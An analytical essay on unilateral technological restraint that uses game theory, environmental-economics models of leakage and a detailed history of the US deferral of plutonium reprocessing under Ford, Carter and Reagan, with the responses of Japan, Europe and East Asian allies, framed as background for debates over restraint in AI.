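# Giving up a technology alone: nuclear power, whether others follow, and restraint in AI

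## What it means to hold back alone, and what theory predicts rivals will do

Unilateral restraint is one actor's decision to forgo, stop or slow a technology without a binding promise that others will do the same. The actor may be a country that closes its nuclear power plants, or a company that delays a product it could already sell. Under a treaty on arms or pollution, each party gives something up in exchange for what the others give up, but an actor that holds back alone gets no formal concession in return. It may not want one, because cost, fear of an accident or public opinion was reason enough to hold back. It may also hope to set an example.

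Countries have been giving up some or all of civil nuclear power on their own for decades. In the 1970s the United States gave up its plans to recover plutonium from the used fuel of power reactors. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The United Arab Emirates renounced the two most sensitive steps in making and recycling nuclear fuel before it had any reactors. Enough time has passed to see which other countries followed, which carried on, and who took over the customers. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where people who want a company or a country to slow down alone tend to expect others to follow, and their opponents expect others to race ahead. Economists have debated those two expectations since the early 1990s, mostly in relation to air pollution.

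### Following, exploitation and leakage

Following means that another actor restrains itself because the first one did. Restraint that merely happens at the same time, or comes later for separate reasons, does not count. Exploitation means that another actor does more of the activity, or takes markets or influence, because the first held back. The word implies no bad faith. A reactor builder that wins an order because a competitor has left the business exploits the departure, even if it would have preferred the competitor to stay.

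Leakage is the share of one actor's reduction that others offset by doing more. If a country makes 100 units less of something and others respond by making 40 more, leakage is 40 percent. The term comes from climate policy, where a limit on carbon emissions in one country can push factories into countries with laxer rules. Leakage can exceed 100 percent, which means the restraint raises the total. For example, *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) reports that some national bans on the computing that produces new bitcoins would raise the world's carbon emissions. This can happen when an activity moves to places with dirtier electricity. Exploitation and leakage often occur together, but leakage measures only quantities, and a rival can gain influence without producing more.

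First-mover disadvantage is the loss an actor bears by restraining itself first while others continue. Business writers use nearly the same term for the problems of firms that *enter* a market first. Montgomery and Lieberman's *First Movers Advantages* listed four of these in 1988: later entrants free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until the technical and commercial uncertainties have cleared, enter through a change of technology, and profit from the pioneer's inertia. Researchers had largely dismissed such drawbacks until then, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The two meanings overlap in one respect, because a country that abandons a technology early also bears the expense of learning how to replace the electricity and what the replacement costs, while latecomers get these lessons free.

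The first actor's aim also matters. Liefferink and Wurzel, in *Leadership and Pioneership*, distinguish pioneers, who act before others whether or not anyone follows, from leaders, who try to attract followers. A lack of followers therefore doesn't mean that a pioneer failed at what it set out to do.

### The nuclear fuel cycle

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and keeps a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so plants enrich the uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. An operator can reach the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers want by repeatedly feeding the product through the same kind of machine. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade already takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

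Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. After a few years the operator removes the used fuel, which is still mostly uranium, with about 1 percent plutonium and a few percent intensely radioactive waste. A country can store this fuel and eventually bury it, or reprocess it by dissolving it in acid and chemically separating the plutonium and uranium. The plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or a bomb. The radiation from used fuel deters almost any thief, but separating the plutonium removes that protection. A large reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a weapon.

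A breeder reactor makes more plutonium fuel than it consumes, by converting uranium-238. It depends on reprocessing, which extracts the new plutonium so that a reactor can burn it.

Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps in the nuclear fuel cycle that can also produce material for bombs. A country can run reactors without either if it buys its fuel abroad and stores the spent fuel, so giving up these steps is a smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear power.

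### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the disagreement over whether others follow an example to a few numbers. Two actors, A and B, each either hold back or carry on. In each cell, A's payoff is on the left and B's is on the right, and higher numbers are better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B carries on |
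|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 24, 24 | 15, 29 |
| A carries on | 29, 15 | 18, 18 |

Both would rather hold back together, and get 24 each, than both carry on and get 18 each. But if A stops first, openly and for good, B gets 24 by holding back too and 29 by carrying on, so B carries on. If A never stops, B gets 15 by holding back and 18 by carrying on, so B still carries on. A's restraint raises B's payoff from 18 to 29 without changing B's best choice.

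**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 24, 24 | 15, 20 |
| A carries on | 20, 15 | 18, 18 |

The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that carrying on while the rival holds back now brings 20 instead of 29. B still does best to carry on if A does (18 against 15), but now does best to hold back if A holds back (24 against 20). B's choice therefore depends on what it expects of A, and B should hold back if it thinks the chance of A's restraint is above three in seven, or about 43 percent. A's example can move that estimate from doubtful to nearly certain, but it must be visible and hard to undo, because a halt that A could end next month leaves B unsure whether A will keep holding back.

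The tables also differ in how going first affects A. A can expect to rise from 18 to 24 in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it falls from 18 to 15, a first-mover disadvantage, while B collects 11. So people who disagree about whether a country should "lead by example" often disagree, without saying so, about how much a rival would gain by carrying on alone. Formal models of an AI race depend on the same number.

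A conditional commitment is a promise of restraint that holds only while named others also restrain themselves. Unlike an unconditional example, it changes the prisoner's dilemma. If A will match whatever B does, B can no longer get 29 by continuing while A holds back. B can only choose between 24 each if both hold back and 18 each if neither does, so it holds back. A must then resist the 29 it could get by continuing after B has stopped, and must convince B beforehand that it will resist.

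### Hoel's model of unilateral cuts

In practice, restraint is usually a matter of degree. The standard treatment is *Global environmental problems* (1991), by the economist Michael Hoel. Each country in his model decides how far to reduce a pollutant that spreads around the globe. It pays for its own reductions, and each additional unit costs more than the last. It benefits from every country's reductions, though each additional unit is worth less as the total grows. Acting alone, each country reduces until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains from that unit. All of them reduce too little because each ignores the benefit to the others.

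Hoel then added a term, h, for the extra value that one country places on each unit of reduction anywhere, beyond what its narrow interest warrants. That country reduces more. The other countries benefit from the cleaner air, so their own last units of reduction become less worthwhile to them and they reduce less. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, because when one actor does less of the harmful activity, others want to do more. Choices are strategic complements if others want to do less as well.

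A small example shows the size of the effect. Two actors each choose a level of activity, e. Each gains 12e − e²/2 from its own activity and suffers damage of 0.25E² from the total, E. An actor expands until the gain from a little more activity, 12 − e, equals the extra damage to itself, 0.5E. Solving for one actor's best level in terms of the other's gives

own level = 8 − (other's level)/3.

Both conditions hold when each chooses 6. The total is 12, and each ends with 54 in gains minus 36 in damage, or 18.

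Now one actor cuts to 4 and stays there. The other's best level becomes 8 − 4/3, which is 6.67. The first actor has given up 2 units, the rival has added 0.67, and the total has fallen by only 1.33. A third of the cut has leaked. The first actor's payoff drops from 18 to 11.56 and the rival's rises from 18 to 29.33. (If the only levels on offer were 4 and 6, the same formulas would give exactly the prisoner's dilemma table above.)

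The leakage rate does not show how little the rival gains by expanding. It would have earned 29 by staying at 6, and expanding brought it only a third of a point more. That expansion lowered the first actor's payoff by 3.44 points, more than half of its total loss of 6.44. Because the rival gains so little, slight embarrassment or administrative friction might prevent leakage through this channel. Getting the rival to match the cut and go down to 4 would take a much larger inducement, because it would have to give up 5.33 points, sixteen times what it gains by expanding. There is a wide range of cases between these two in which rivals neither follow nor expand, and the record of real technologies may well contain many of them.

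The more rivals there are, the more of a cut they cancel. If every actor has the same gains and damages as in the example, two rivals together cancel half of a cut, four cancel two thirds, and ten cancel five sixths. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, worked through a version with five countries and somewhat different numbers. The concerned country raises its reductions from 30 to 40, and the other four each lower theirs from 47 to 46. Total reductions grow from 218 to 224, so the other countries cancel 40 percent of the extra effort.

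In each of these cases, less than the whole cut leaks. Finus (2000), in *Game Theory and International Environmental Co-operation*, gives the general rule that a single actor's response lies between zero and a full offset. Its size depends on how fast the damage from one more unit grows compared with how fast the gain from one more unit shrinks. If the damage from one more unit does not grow at all, leakage is zero. For instance, if damage in the example were 6E instead of 0.25E², every unit would do 6 points of damage however many came before. Each actor would then expand until 12 − e = 6, and so choose 6 whatever the other did. If one cut to 4, the other would stay at 6.

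By the same reasoning, if each further unit does less damage than the one before, the rival will cut too, out of pure self-interest. A taboo works somewhat like this, since the first violation does more harm than the twentieth.

| Damage to each actor from the total E | Extra damage from one more unit | Rival's level after a cut from 6 to 4 | New total | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25E² | grows | 6.67 | 10.67 | 33% |
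| 6E | constant | 6 | 10 | 0% |
| 9E − 0.125E² | shrinks | 5.33 | 9.33 | −33% |

For power reactors, the middle row looks like a reasonable first guess. Closing a reactor in one country hardly changes the harm that a new reactor in another country might do, so there is little reason to expect a government to build more because the world has become safer. It is harder to guess for separated plutonium. If the danger is that separating plutonium becomes normal, one country's abstention does the most good while few others have started.

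Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to press their government into unilateral cuts (quoted in Brandt 2003, *Unilateral actions*). Such a cut does lower total emissions, and Hoel showed that it raises the countries' combined welfare if the country making it is the one that gains least from a further unit of reduction. (In the two-actor example, where both gain equally, combined payoffs rise from 36 to 40.89.) But if negotiations follow, a country that has already cut has less to bargain with, and total emissions may end higher than if it had waited. In the example, before anyone cuts, an agreement on 4 each would raise both actors' payoffs from 18 to 24, so both would sign. After one has gone to 4 on its own and shown that it will stay there, the rival already gets 29.33 and would lose by signing.

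In Hoel's model, countries decide simultaneously. Sturm and Weimann also solved a version in which one country moves first and foresees the response, and found that a selfish first mover does less for the environment than it would under simultaneous choice. In the two-actor example, it would raise its activity from 6 to 7.64 and the rival would cut back to 5.45, leaving a larger total of 13.09. Where choices are substitutes, a first mover gains by raising its activity, so an actor that moves first by cutting gives up that advantage.

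The model has two weaknesses. First, Brandt points out that Hoel takes h as given rather than explaining it, because a country that understood how others would respond would not choose to act as if it had this extra concern. Second, Hoel deliberately left out imitation. Sturm and Weimann quote him as saying "I do not take up the question" of whether one country's action leads others to behave similarly. His result therefore describes what purely selfish and fully informed rivals do, and is not evidence that real rivals are like that.

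### Leakage through markets

Constant damage rules out only one kind of leakage, in which rivals do less because the problem has become less pressing. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, distinguish this free riding from a substitution effect that works through trade and an income effect that depends on whether cuts elsewhere make a country richer or poorer. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, detail two ways leakage can occur through markets.

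One route for leakage is the price of inputs. When a country stops buying a fuel, the price falls and others buy more. This leakage is smaller if the country is a big part of the market, because fewer buyers remain to increase their purchases. It approaches 100 percent if suppliers will sell the same quantity at any price. The other route is the product itself. Producers elsewhere make the goods that the country no longer makes, and the damage depends on how cleanly they work. Neither route requires anyone abroad to consider the country's motives or even know about its decision.

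These are probably the channels to watch for a technology that companies export. A government that ends its reactor or fuel exports removes one seller without reducing the number of countries that want to buy. What happens next depends on whether other sellers have spare capacity and what conditions they attach to their sales.

### How an example might still find followers

Schwerhoff and colleagues weigh the three routes of leakage (free riding and the two markets) against six ways a first mover could induce others to cut. They say the first mover should compare the cost of its last unit of restraint with the benefit of that unit multiplied by one plus the others' response, which is how much they cut for each unit it cuts. In the two-actor example the response is minus a third, so each unit the first mover gives up lowers the total by two thirds of a unit. If others follow, the multiplier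 rises above one.

In the payoff tables, B earns 29 by carrying on alone and 24 by joining in the restraint. Another party's example will lead B to follow if it lowers the payoff from carrying on below 24, or if it changes how B sees the whole table.

*Information about danger* does the latter. In the two-actor example, A is at 4 and B chooses between 4 and 6. If B comes to believe that damage is 0.4E² rather than 0.25E², it expects 14.4 from holding back and 14 from carrying on, so it holds back. But A would like B to stop whether or not the danger is real, so B has little reason to take A's word for it. Brandt addresses this problem for the costs of cutting pollution, and the same logic applies to danger. Suppose one country studies the matter and learns privately that cuts are cheap. It cannot prove this with documents, because a country that had found the opposite would have every reason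 to falsify its own. It can make its claim credible by cutting so deeply that no country facing high costs would find it worthwhile to bluff by doing the same.

This works only to the extent that what is true for one actor is true for the other. Brandt shows that below some degree of correlation, signalling is no longer worthwhile. If a country closes reactors because they stand on an earthquake fault, a country on stable rock learns very little from it. Brandt also warns of a problem he compares to the winner's curse in auctions. The country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the greatest response, and therefore the one most likely to have overestimated it.

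*Lower costs of the alternative* can lead other countries to follow without being persuaded. A country that gives up one technology has to develop another, and if the substitute becomes cheap, every country gains less from carrying on with the old one. In Brandt's example, if one country shows that it can fit wind turbines into its grid at low cost, other windy countries learn that they can too. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite modelling by Bosetti and De Cian in which leakage through energy markets grows slightly at first, but the spread of technology then outweighs both leakage and free riding. A small country may prove that the alternative works as well as a large one could, but it pays for less of the research.

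*Norms* work through a sense of what is proper. *Leadership and International Climate Cooperation* (Schwerhoff 2013) takes two examples from the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky. Britain acted alone against oil pollution in 1967, which led to an international convention on intervening at sea after oil spills. The United States acted alone in 1970, and a convention on pollution from ships followed. A norm penalizes a country for carrying on, through damage to its reputation or trouble at home. In the table, the penalty has to exceed 5 to make B hold back, and a penalty of 9 turns the prisoner's dilemma into exactly the stag hunt.

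*Reciprocity* is the wish to answer a sacrifice with a sacrifice. It has the same effect on the numbers, but it depends on B seeing that A has really given something up, so B would not reciprocate if A abandoned something it no longer wanted. Schwerhoff admits that there is no immediate reason why nations should behave like people in economists' laboratories, but argues that governments show signs of reciprocity, since some cooperate on climate where a strictly selfish government would not. Laboratory experiments on leading by example have themselves had mixed results.

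Researchers disagree about the net effect. Schwerhoff and colleagues think that positive responses may well outweigh leakage, though they grant that most of the effects are hard to quantify. *Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change*, a reply to an earlier article by Schwerhoff, finds shortcomings in the arguments from reciprocity, signalling and cost reductions, and cites free riding and leakage as opposing effects. Schwerhoff's own survey reports an estimate by Bréchet and colleagues that other large emitters would hardly change their policies in either direction in response to European leadership. That fits the observation that a rival gains little by reacting and would lose a good deal by following. Theory therefore identifies the mechanisms, but judging their strength requires looking at actual cases.

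### Telling following from a common shock

A common shock is an event, such as a reactor accident, that influences several actors at once. Their responses can look just like imitation. If four governments turn against nuclear power in the year after an accident, three may seem to have followed the first to announce its decision, even if each was reacting to the accident.

Britain's action in 1967 shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a country's conduct from the effect of the event that prompted it. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* had run aground off Cornwall and was spilling crude oil that reached British and French beaches, so Britain bombed the wreck. Every country with a coast could see what such a wreck might do. The bombing may have forced the legal question onto the agenda, but the oil might have done so anyway.

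The most useful evidence on whether countries are responding to an accident or to another government's example comes from countries exposed to only one of the two. After an accident, some countries have close ties to the first government that acts, through a shared language, market or parliament, and others have none. If both groups turn away from the technology at the same rate, the accident explains the change. If the closely tied countries turn away more often, and were no more hostile to the technology beforehand, the example explains some of the change. A government that gives up the technology when there has been no accident around that time provides even better evidence, because fear of an accident can't explain any restraint that follows.

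The dates of decisions can help show whether one actor followed another, if one knows which mechanism to look for. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite research by Volden on American states, which were more likely to copy another state's policy if it had succeeded there. Learning of this kind has to wait for results, so a government that restrains itself three weeks after the first one cannot have learned from them. It may have responded to a norm or to the sacrifice itself, but a shock that affected both governments is the more likely cause. Plans that predate the first actor's restraint are evidence against any kind of following, since a company that had cancelled its project in the spring was not persuaded by a rival's announcement in the summer.

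Cabinet minutes and internal memoranda written before a decision are better evidence of outside influence than speeches made after it, since politicians like to cite respected foreign examples for what they meant to do anyway. Copied details, such as the same deadline, the same exemption or a clause translated word for word, are also good evidence. If the first actor later changes its mind, the response can also help show why others followed. Those who were reciprocating a sacrifice should reconsider once it ends, whereas those who had learned that an alternative was cheap have no reason to.

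Claims that a rival exploited someone else's withdrawal need the same checks, but seldom get them. A rival's growth after the withdrawal proves little if it was already growing. The test is whether it built or sold more than it would have otherwise, and order books and licence applications from before the withdrawal are usually the best guide to that. A country that had twenty reactors on order before its neighbour closed any is not exploiting the closures by finishing them. But a supplier that wins a tender just after the neighbour's firm pulls out of it probably is exploiting the withdrawal.

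## The United States gives up plutonium reprocessing, 1976 to 1981

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Until then, the United States had encouraged its allies to plan on reprocessing. Less than three years later, President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, without a promise from any other country to do the same. Every government saw the Indian test, so it could have changed their policies whatever the United States did. But other governments had already reacted to the test by the time Carter made his decision, which makes it easier to tell which of their later choices were influenced by American restraint.

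### Ford, Carter and an unfinished plant

The United States did not have much reprocessing to give up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), a plant at West Valley, New York, ran from 1966 to 1972 and never reopened, because it could not meet stricter regulations. General Electric abandoned a second plant, in Illinois, before it opened. Exxon applied for a licence for a third in 1976 and never got a final answer. That left Barnwell, in South Carolina, where Allied-General Nuclear Services had been building a plant since 1970. It was designed to process about 1,500 tonnes of used fuel a year. At 1 percent plutonium, that would have yielded about 15 tonnes of plutonium a year, nearly 1,900 times the 8 kilograms that could be enough for a weapon.

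President Ford, Carter's predecessor, worked first on exports. His administration brought the main nuclear supplier countries together in London in April 1975, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stay out of reprocessing. He turned to American plants only on 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, in a statement transcribed as *President Ford* (1976). He said that the United States should go ahead with reprocessing only if there was "sound reason to conclude" that the world could overcome the risk of proliferation, and he told federal agencies to delay it until then. He asked every country to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years, but did not ask any of them to stop reprocessing at home. He offered binding letters of intent for the supply of American fuel to customer countries that stayed out of both technologies.

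Ford gave up less than it might seem. According to Frontline's *Presidential Actions*, a short history of the policy, Barnwell faced a delay anyway. Public hearings on its environmental effects could easily have taken two years, and the government had not yet designed the part of the plant that would prepare the waste for disposal. Industry experts who studied Ford's wording thought it allowed him to open Barnwell after the election.

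After Ford lost the election, Carter announced on 7 April 1977 that the United States would "defer indefinitely" the commercial reprocessing and recycling of plutonium, and that Barnwell would get no federal encouragement or money. He also postponed the commercial use of breeder reactors, promised more American enrichment so that other countries could buy fuel, and kept the existing embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Later that year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, ended most of its proceedings on plutonium fuel, and Carter vetoed a bill that would have authorized the spending.

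Carter had less success with the Clinch River breeder, a demonstration reactor planned for Tennessee at a cost of about $2 billion. In May 1977 he proposed to hold back $31.8 million of its budget and reduce the project to design work. Congress resisted and kept funding the reactor until 1983. The GAO, the auditing office of Congress, still described it as a topic of heated debate several years after Carter's proposal. The Japanese and French governments could therefore see that the president had turned away from plutonium while Congress was still paying for a plutonium reactor. This was not the kind of visible, hard-to-undo restraint needed to change a rival's expectations.

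### What Carter asked of other countries

Later accounts describe the decision as an attempt to lead by example. A. David Rossin, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy and a persistent critic of the policy, writes in *U. S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that Carter expected other nations to follow the American lead. According to Frontline, Carter declared that reprocessing should not proceed anywhere in the world. In the official text, reproduced in *Presidential Documents* (1977), Carter wrote of the danger from a "further spread of sensitive technologies" and proposed talks with suppliers and customers. Neither claim appears in that text.

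Carter was more explicit in his spoken remarks that day. According to the White House's *Nuclear Power Policy* (1977), he told reporters that the United States was "not trying to impose our will" on Japan, France, Britain and West Germany, which already had reprocessing plants and lacked America's supplies of other fuel. He hoped they would join in a worldwide understanding of the threat. *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a wire report from the time at Papers Past, likewise reports that Carter had no desire to stop France and Germany from using their plants, but would urge them not to sell such plants to others. It also lists a pledge to urge other nations to follow the American lead, so the idea of setting an example was present from the first day.

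Asked again on 25 April, in a session with *European Newspaper Journalists* (1977), Carter repeated that he was not telling allies what to do within their own countries. He said he would prefer that they not sell reprocessing plants abroad, especially to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and said of American restraint that "the process has to start somewhere". He also guessed that American action might lead other countries to join in, but he was talking about saving energy, not reprocessing.

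Inside the government the aim was broader, and Carter directed his agencies to "seek a pause among all nations in sensitive nuclear developments", with the American deferral as part of that pause. The directive is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). State Department officials had advised him that the domestic programme, more than anything else, would signal American intentions abroad. Takeda (2010), in *Relationship in the 1970s and Nuclear Power Development*, likewise describes the administration as calling on its allies to stop.

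Carter publicly asked other suppliers not to spread the technology to new countries. Privately, he also wanted the countries that already had it to pause while everyone studied alternatives. He did not ask France or Britain to close a working plant, so it would be unfair to call the policy a failure because they kept theirs open. Whether they paused is a fairer test, since that is what he sought from them.

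The State Department advised that deferral would show there was "no economic need" for the United States to proceed. Brandt analysed this kind of signal in the case of pollution cuts and found that it persuades only if the two countries' circumstances are alike. The United States had its own coal, oil, gas and uranium, and Carter repeatedly said that Japan and Western Europe did not. They could therefore learn very little from the American decision about whether they could do without plutonium.

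### Japan and the Tokai plant

Carter had counted Japan among the countries with plants in operation, but its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, was only about to start. The plant would process fuel that Japan had bought from the United States, and an earlier nuclear agreement gave Washington a say over that. Japan was therefore the one major ally that the United States could try to influence by more than example.

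In February 1977, before the announcement, an American official told a Japanese diplomat that plutonium from ordinary power reactors could be made into weapons, contrary to common belief, according to The Japan Times's *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013). A week after Carter's speech, Ryukichi Imai, a consultant to the Japanese foreign ministry, came to Washington to outline a possible solution, according to the State Department's *Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977). He conceded that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel and that Japan had no need to commercialize it soon, but said Japan had to keep learning how to extract, handle and burn it. He suggested limiting such work to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. The Americans found this frankly discriminatory and also worried about the precedent.

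*Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) reports that Mike Mansfield, the American ambassador in Tokyo, called Tokai the most critical issue between the two countries. Prime Minister Fukuda called it a matter of life and death. State Department officials worked out three possible compromises. Japan could run the plant as a test bed for international inspection. It could reprocess a limited amount of fuel while experimenting with "co-processing", which keeps plutonium blended with uranium so that the product can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Or it could rebuild the plant for co-processing experiments alone, which would have delayed the start. Carter had suggested the third option himself but accepted the second, and the two governments settled in September 1977. The Japan Times, in *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant*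 (2003), credits Mansfield with persuading Carter for the sake of the alliance.

Japan made concessions so that it could run its plant. It put off building a facility to turn plutonium solution into solid plutonium oxide, though it had already paid a West German firm 5 million dollars of the 15 million due. It also agreed to make no "major moves" towards a second plant, with a planned capacity of 1,500 tonnes a year, while the international study of fuel cycles was under way. Japan later adopted a method that mixes plutonium with uranium before turning it into powder, a partial version of what the Americans had wanted. These were real restraints, and all of them came from a negotiation in which the United States could withhold the fuel. The documents that the National Security Archive published contain no sign that Barnwell's idleness influenced anyone in Tokyo.

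Mansfield later judged that Japan would not go so far towards American wishes that it cut itself off from the European consensus, because it did not want to fall behind in energy. In the terms of the payoff tables, Japan's choice may have depended on what others did, as in a stag hunt, but the others that mattered were the Europeans, who were continuing with reprocessing.

### France, Britain and West Germany

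A 1980 decision paper for Carter, the Policy Review Committee's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions*, explained why other countries had not followed the United States. It reported that most of the key industrial countries worried even more than the United States about energy security and remained committed to breeders and large reprocessing plants. Many of them, including France and Britain, also thought reprocessing was desirable before waste disposal, even if it was not technically necessary. West Germany, Belgium, Italy and Japan wanted to keep the option of recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors.

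France and Britain had a further reason, as they sold reprocessing to other countries. France was building a new plant at La Hague, in Normandy, and Britain was preparing one at Windscale (now Sellafield), on the Cumbrian coast. Japan had committed to pay 27 percent of the construction costs of the new European plants, and its fuel made up 24 percent of their planned throughput. An American official wrote in 1979 that Britain and France wanted to charge Japan a high premium that would help fund construction.

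Britain is the clearest case of a government that knew of the American example and declined to follow it. In May 1977, Prime Minister Callaghan told Parliament that he and Carter agreed on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while letting nuclear power play its part (Hansard, 1977). A public inquiry into the proposed reprocessing plant at Windscale ran through the second half of that year. The inspector recommended building the plant, and Parliament approved it in 1978.

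France and Britain won customers that an American plant might have served, and Rossin argues that the United States could have offered reprocessing commercially as they did. But both countries were in the business before 1977, and some of their Japanese contracts predated Carter's announcement. American policy probably reduced their business on balance, because the U.S. government used its rights over exported fuel to examine Japanese shipments to Europe one at a time. At a U.S. House hearing, a committee chairman said that a shipment of Tokyo Electric's fuel to Windscale had been before Congress for the 15 legislative days required by law, and was still on hold after he wrote to the president with his concerns.

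West Germany was also attached to breeder reactors, and its law treated reprocessing as the normal way to deal with used fuel. Rossin reports that some European leaders suspected the United States, which was rich in coal, oil and gas, of seeking an economic advantage, or of trying to win back its lead in nuclear technology by persuading others to drop theirs. If a restraint does little harm to the country that adopts it first but would do a lot of harm to its rivals, the rivals have no reason to reciprocate it as a sacrifice and some reason to see it as a manoeuvre.

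### The fuel cycle evaluation and the 1978 Act

Carter's main offer to the doubters was a joint study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. More than thirty countries took part at the start, and technical working groups compared ways to fuel reactors and handle the waste. The White House wanted the study to find fuel cycles that did not expose plutonium, and to give governments a reason to wait before committing themselves.

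It failed at the first of these. According to the National Security Archive, the participants would not rank fuel cycles by how much they would help someone build a bomb, and they found no technical remedy for the risks of reprocessing. European delegates insisted that separated plutonium was not significantly more dangerous than used fuel, which one American official privately called intellectually dishonest. The Policy Review Committee was more encouraged by the outcome, believing that many countries now accepted that plutonium posed a risk, that recycling it in ordinary reactors was marginally economic at best, that waste disposal did not require it, and that uranium would last into the next century. These governments had largely accepted the American case on costs but kept their programmes for security of supply.

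The study had a little success as a pause. Japan put off its second plant while the meetings went on. A report from Japan's own atomic research institute concluded that the country did not need the plant, a finding White House staff called "something of a bombshell". But the study had a fixed end, and when it was over, the governments that had put off decisions because of it asked Washington for answers.

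The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which Carter had proposed, required countries that bought American fuel to get American approval before reprocessing it or passing it on to a third country. The Act also required the United States to renegotiate older agreements that lacked these terms. The agreement with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organization, was the largest gap because it gave the United States no such veto. Carter signed an order in 1980 letting trade with Euratom continue, and his successors kept extending it until 1995.

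In practice, the law affected the wrong countries. The Policy Review Committee noted that case-by-case approval applied only to Japan, Sweden, Spain and Switzerland, and that Japan accounted for over 90 percent of the affected fuel to be reprocessed by 2000. Imai complained that the United States "no longer can impose upon the world its version of truth". Most customers had come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier. Some of that reputation predated the Act, because American enrichment plants had been unable to take new orders since mid-1974.

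By 1980 officials were arguing about whether to relax the policy on allies' reprocessing. Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, wanted to approve it for years at a time. He thought that allies would reprocess whatever Washington did, and that American influence would achieve more on matters such as export controls. Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council replied that the United States controlled more than half the fuel that could go to the new European plants, and could make them a doubtful investment by using its veto strictly. The Policy Review Committee estimated that the United States controlled much less of that fuel, little beyond Japan's share. If that was right, the threat was weak. The committee also warned that a strict veto might push Japan into building its second plant sooner. Carter lost the 1980 election before he settled the argument.

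### South Korea, Taiwan and the pledges on exports

South Korea and Taiwan did give up reprocessing, but Carter's example cannot have been the cause, because they did so before he took office. Ford was already welcoming "the decisions of those nations to forgo such activities" in October 1976, in the same statement in which he first held back American plants. Both governments depended on the United States for military protection, reactors and fuel. South Korea dropped its purchase of a small French reprocessing plant early in 1976, after American officials made clear what it might lose. In 1980 the Policy Review Committee reported that Washington had "successfully dealt with" both cases. Washington had made no real progress with India, Pakistan or South Africa, where it had less to withhold.

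Using this leverage involved some unfairness, which Smith openly acknowledged. He wrote that the administration was trying to prevent reprocessing in Argentina and Brazil while condoning it in Japan, and that the only alternatives were to export nothing or to treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany. South Koreans kept asking why they could not do what the Japanese were doing. Japan's reprocessing plant was a more relevant example to them than the absence of one in the United States.

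France and West Germany came closer to following the United States on exports. In 1975 West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in 1976 France signed a contract for a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. According to a paper in the Ford Library, the United States had been ineffective in trying to talk either country out of such sales. But in December 1976 France announced that it would authorize no more exports of reprocessing plants for the time being, and West Germany announced a similar policy in June 1977. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, while West Germany kept its deal with Brazil.

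The French pledge came less than two months after Ford called for a three-year halt, and four months before Carter gave up anything. The German pledge came two months after Carter's speech. Both governments had seen the Indian test, were meeting regularly with other suppliers in London, and were under direct American pressure. The United States was also asking them to match an embargo it already had on such exports. These explanations can't be fully separated. But France and Germany gave up only a handful of future sales, and each could see that its main competitors were making the same promise. The pledges therefore look more like a conditional commitment among a few sellers than imitation of an American sacrifice. Neither government extended its pledge to the plants it ran at home, where it would have had to give up much more.

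Frontline's history is hostile to Carter but acknowledges that American policy encouraged opposition parties and activists in countries where nuclear power had become a political issue. A foreign example could influence a government this way, through its voters. The influence would take years to show, and by then it would be hard to separate from the effect of the protesters' own reasons.

### Reagan lifts the ban and the industry stays away

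On 8 October 1981 President Reagan announced that he was lifting the indefinite ban on commercial reprocessing. In his statement (Reagan Library 1981), he blamed federal regulation for much of the nuclear industry's trouble. Barnwell's owners could now proceed if Carter's decision had been all that was stopping them. But the Congressional Research Service cites a letter of 15 October in which Allied Corporation told the energy secretary that reprocessing was commercially impracticable and that a private company could not sustain the project, and Allied halted work on the plant.

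Rossin's explanation is that years of uncertainty had destroyed the prospect of private investment. This seems partly right, because a plant that takes a decade to build will outlast several presidents, and investors had just seen two of them change the rules. But American utilities were also cancelling reactors, which reduced both the supply of used fuel and the demand for any substitute for fresh uranium. The breeder reactors that were supposed to need the plutonium kept being delayed. Barnwell would probably have struggled to sell its product in 1985.

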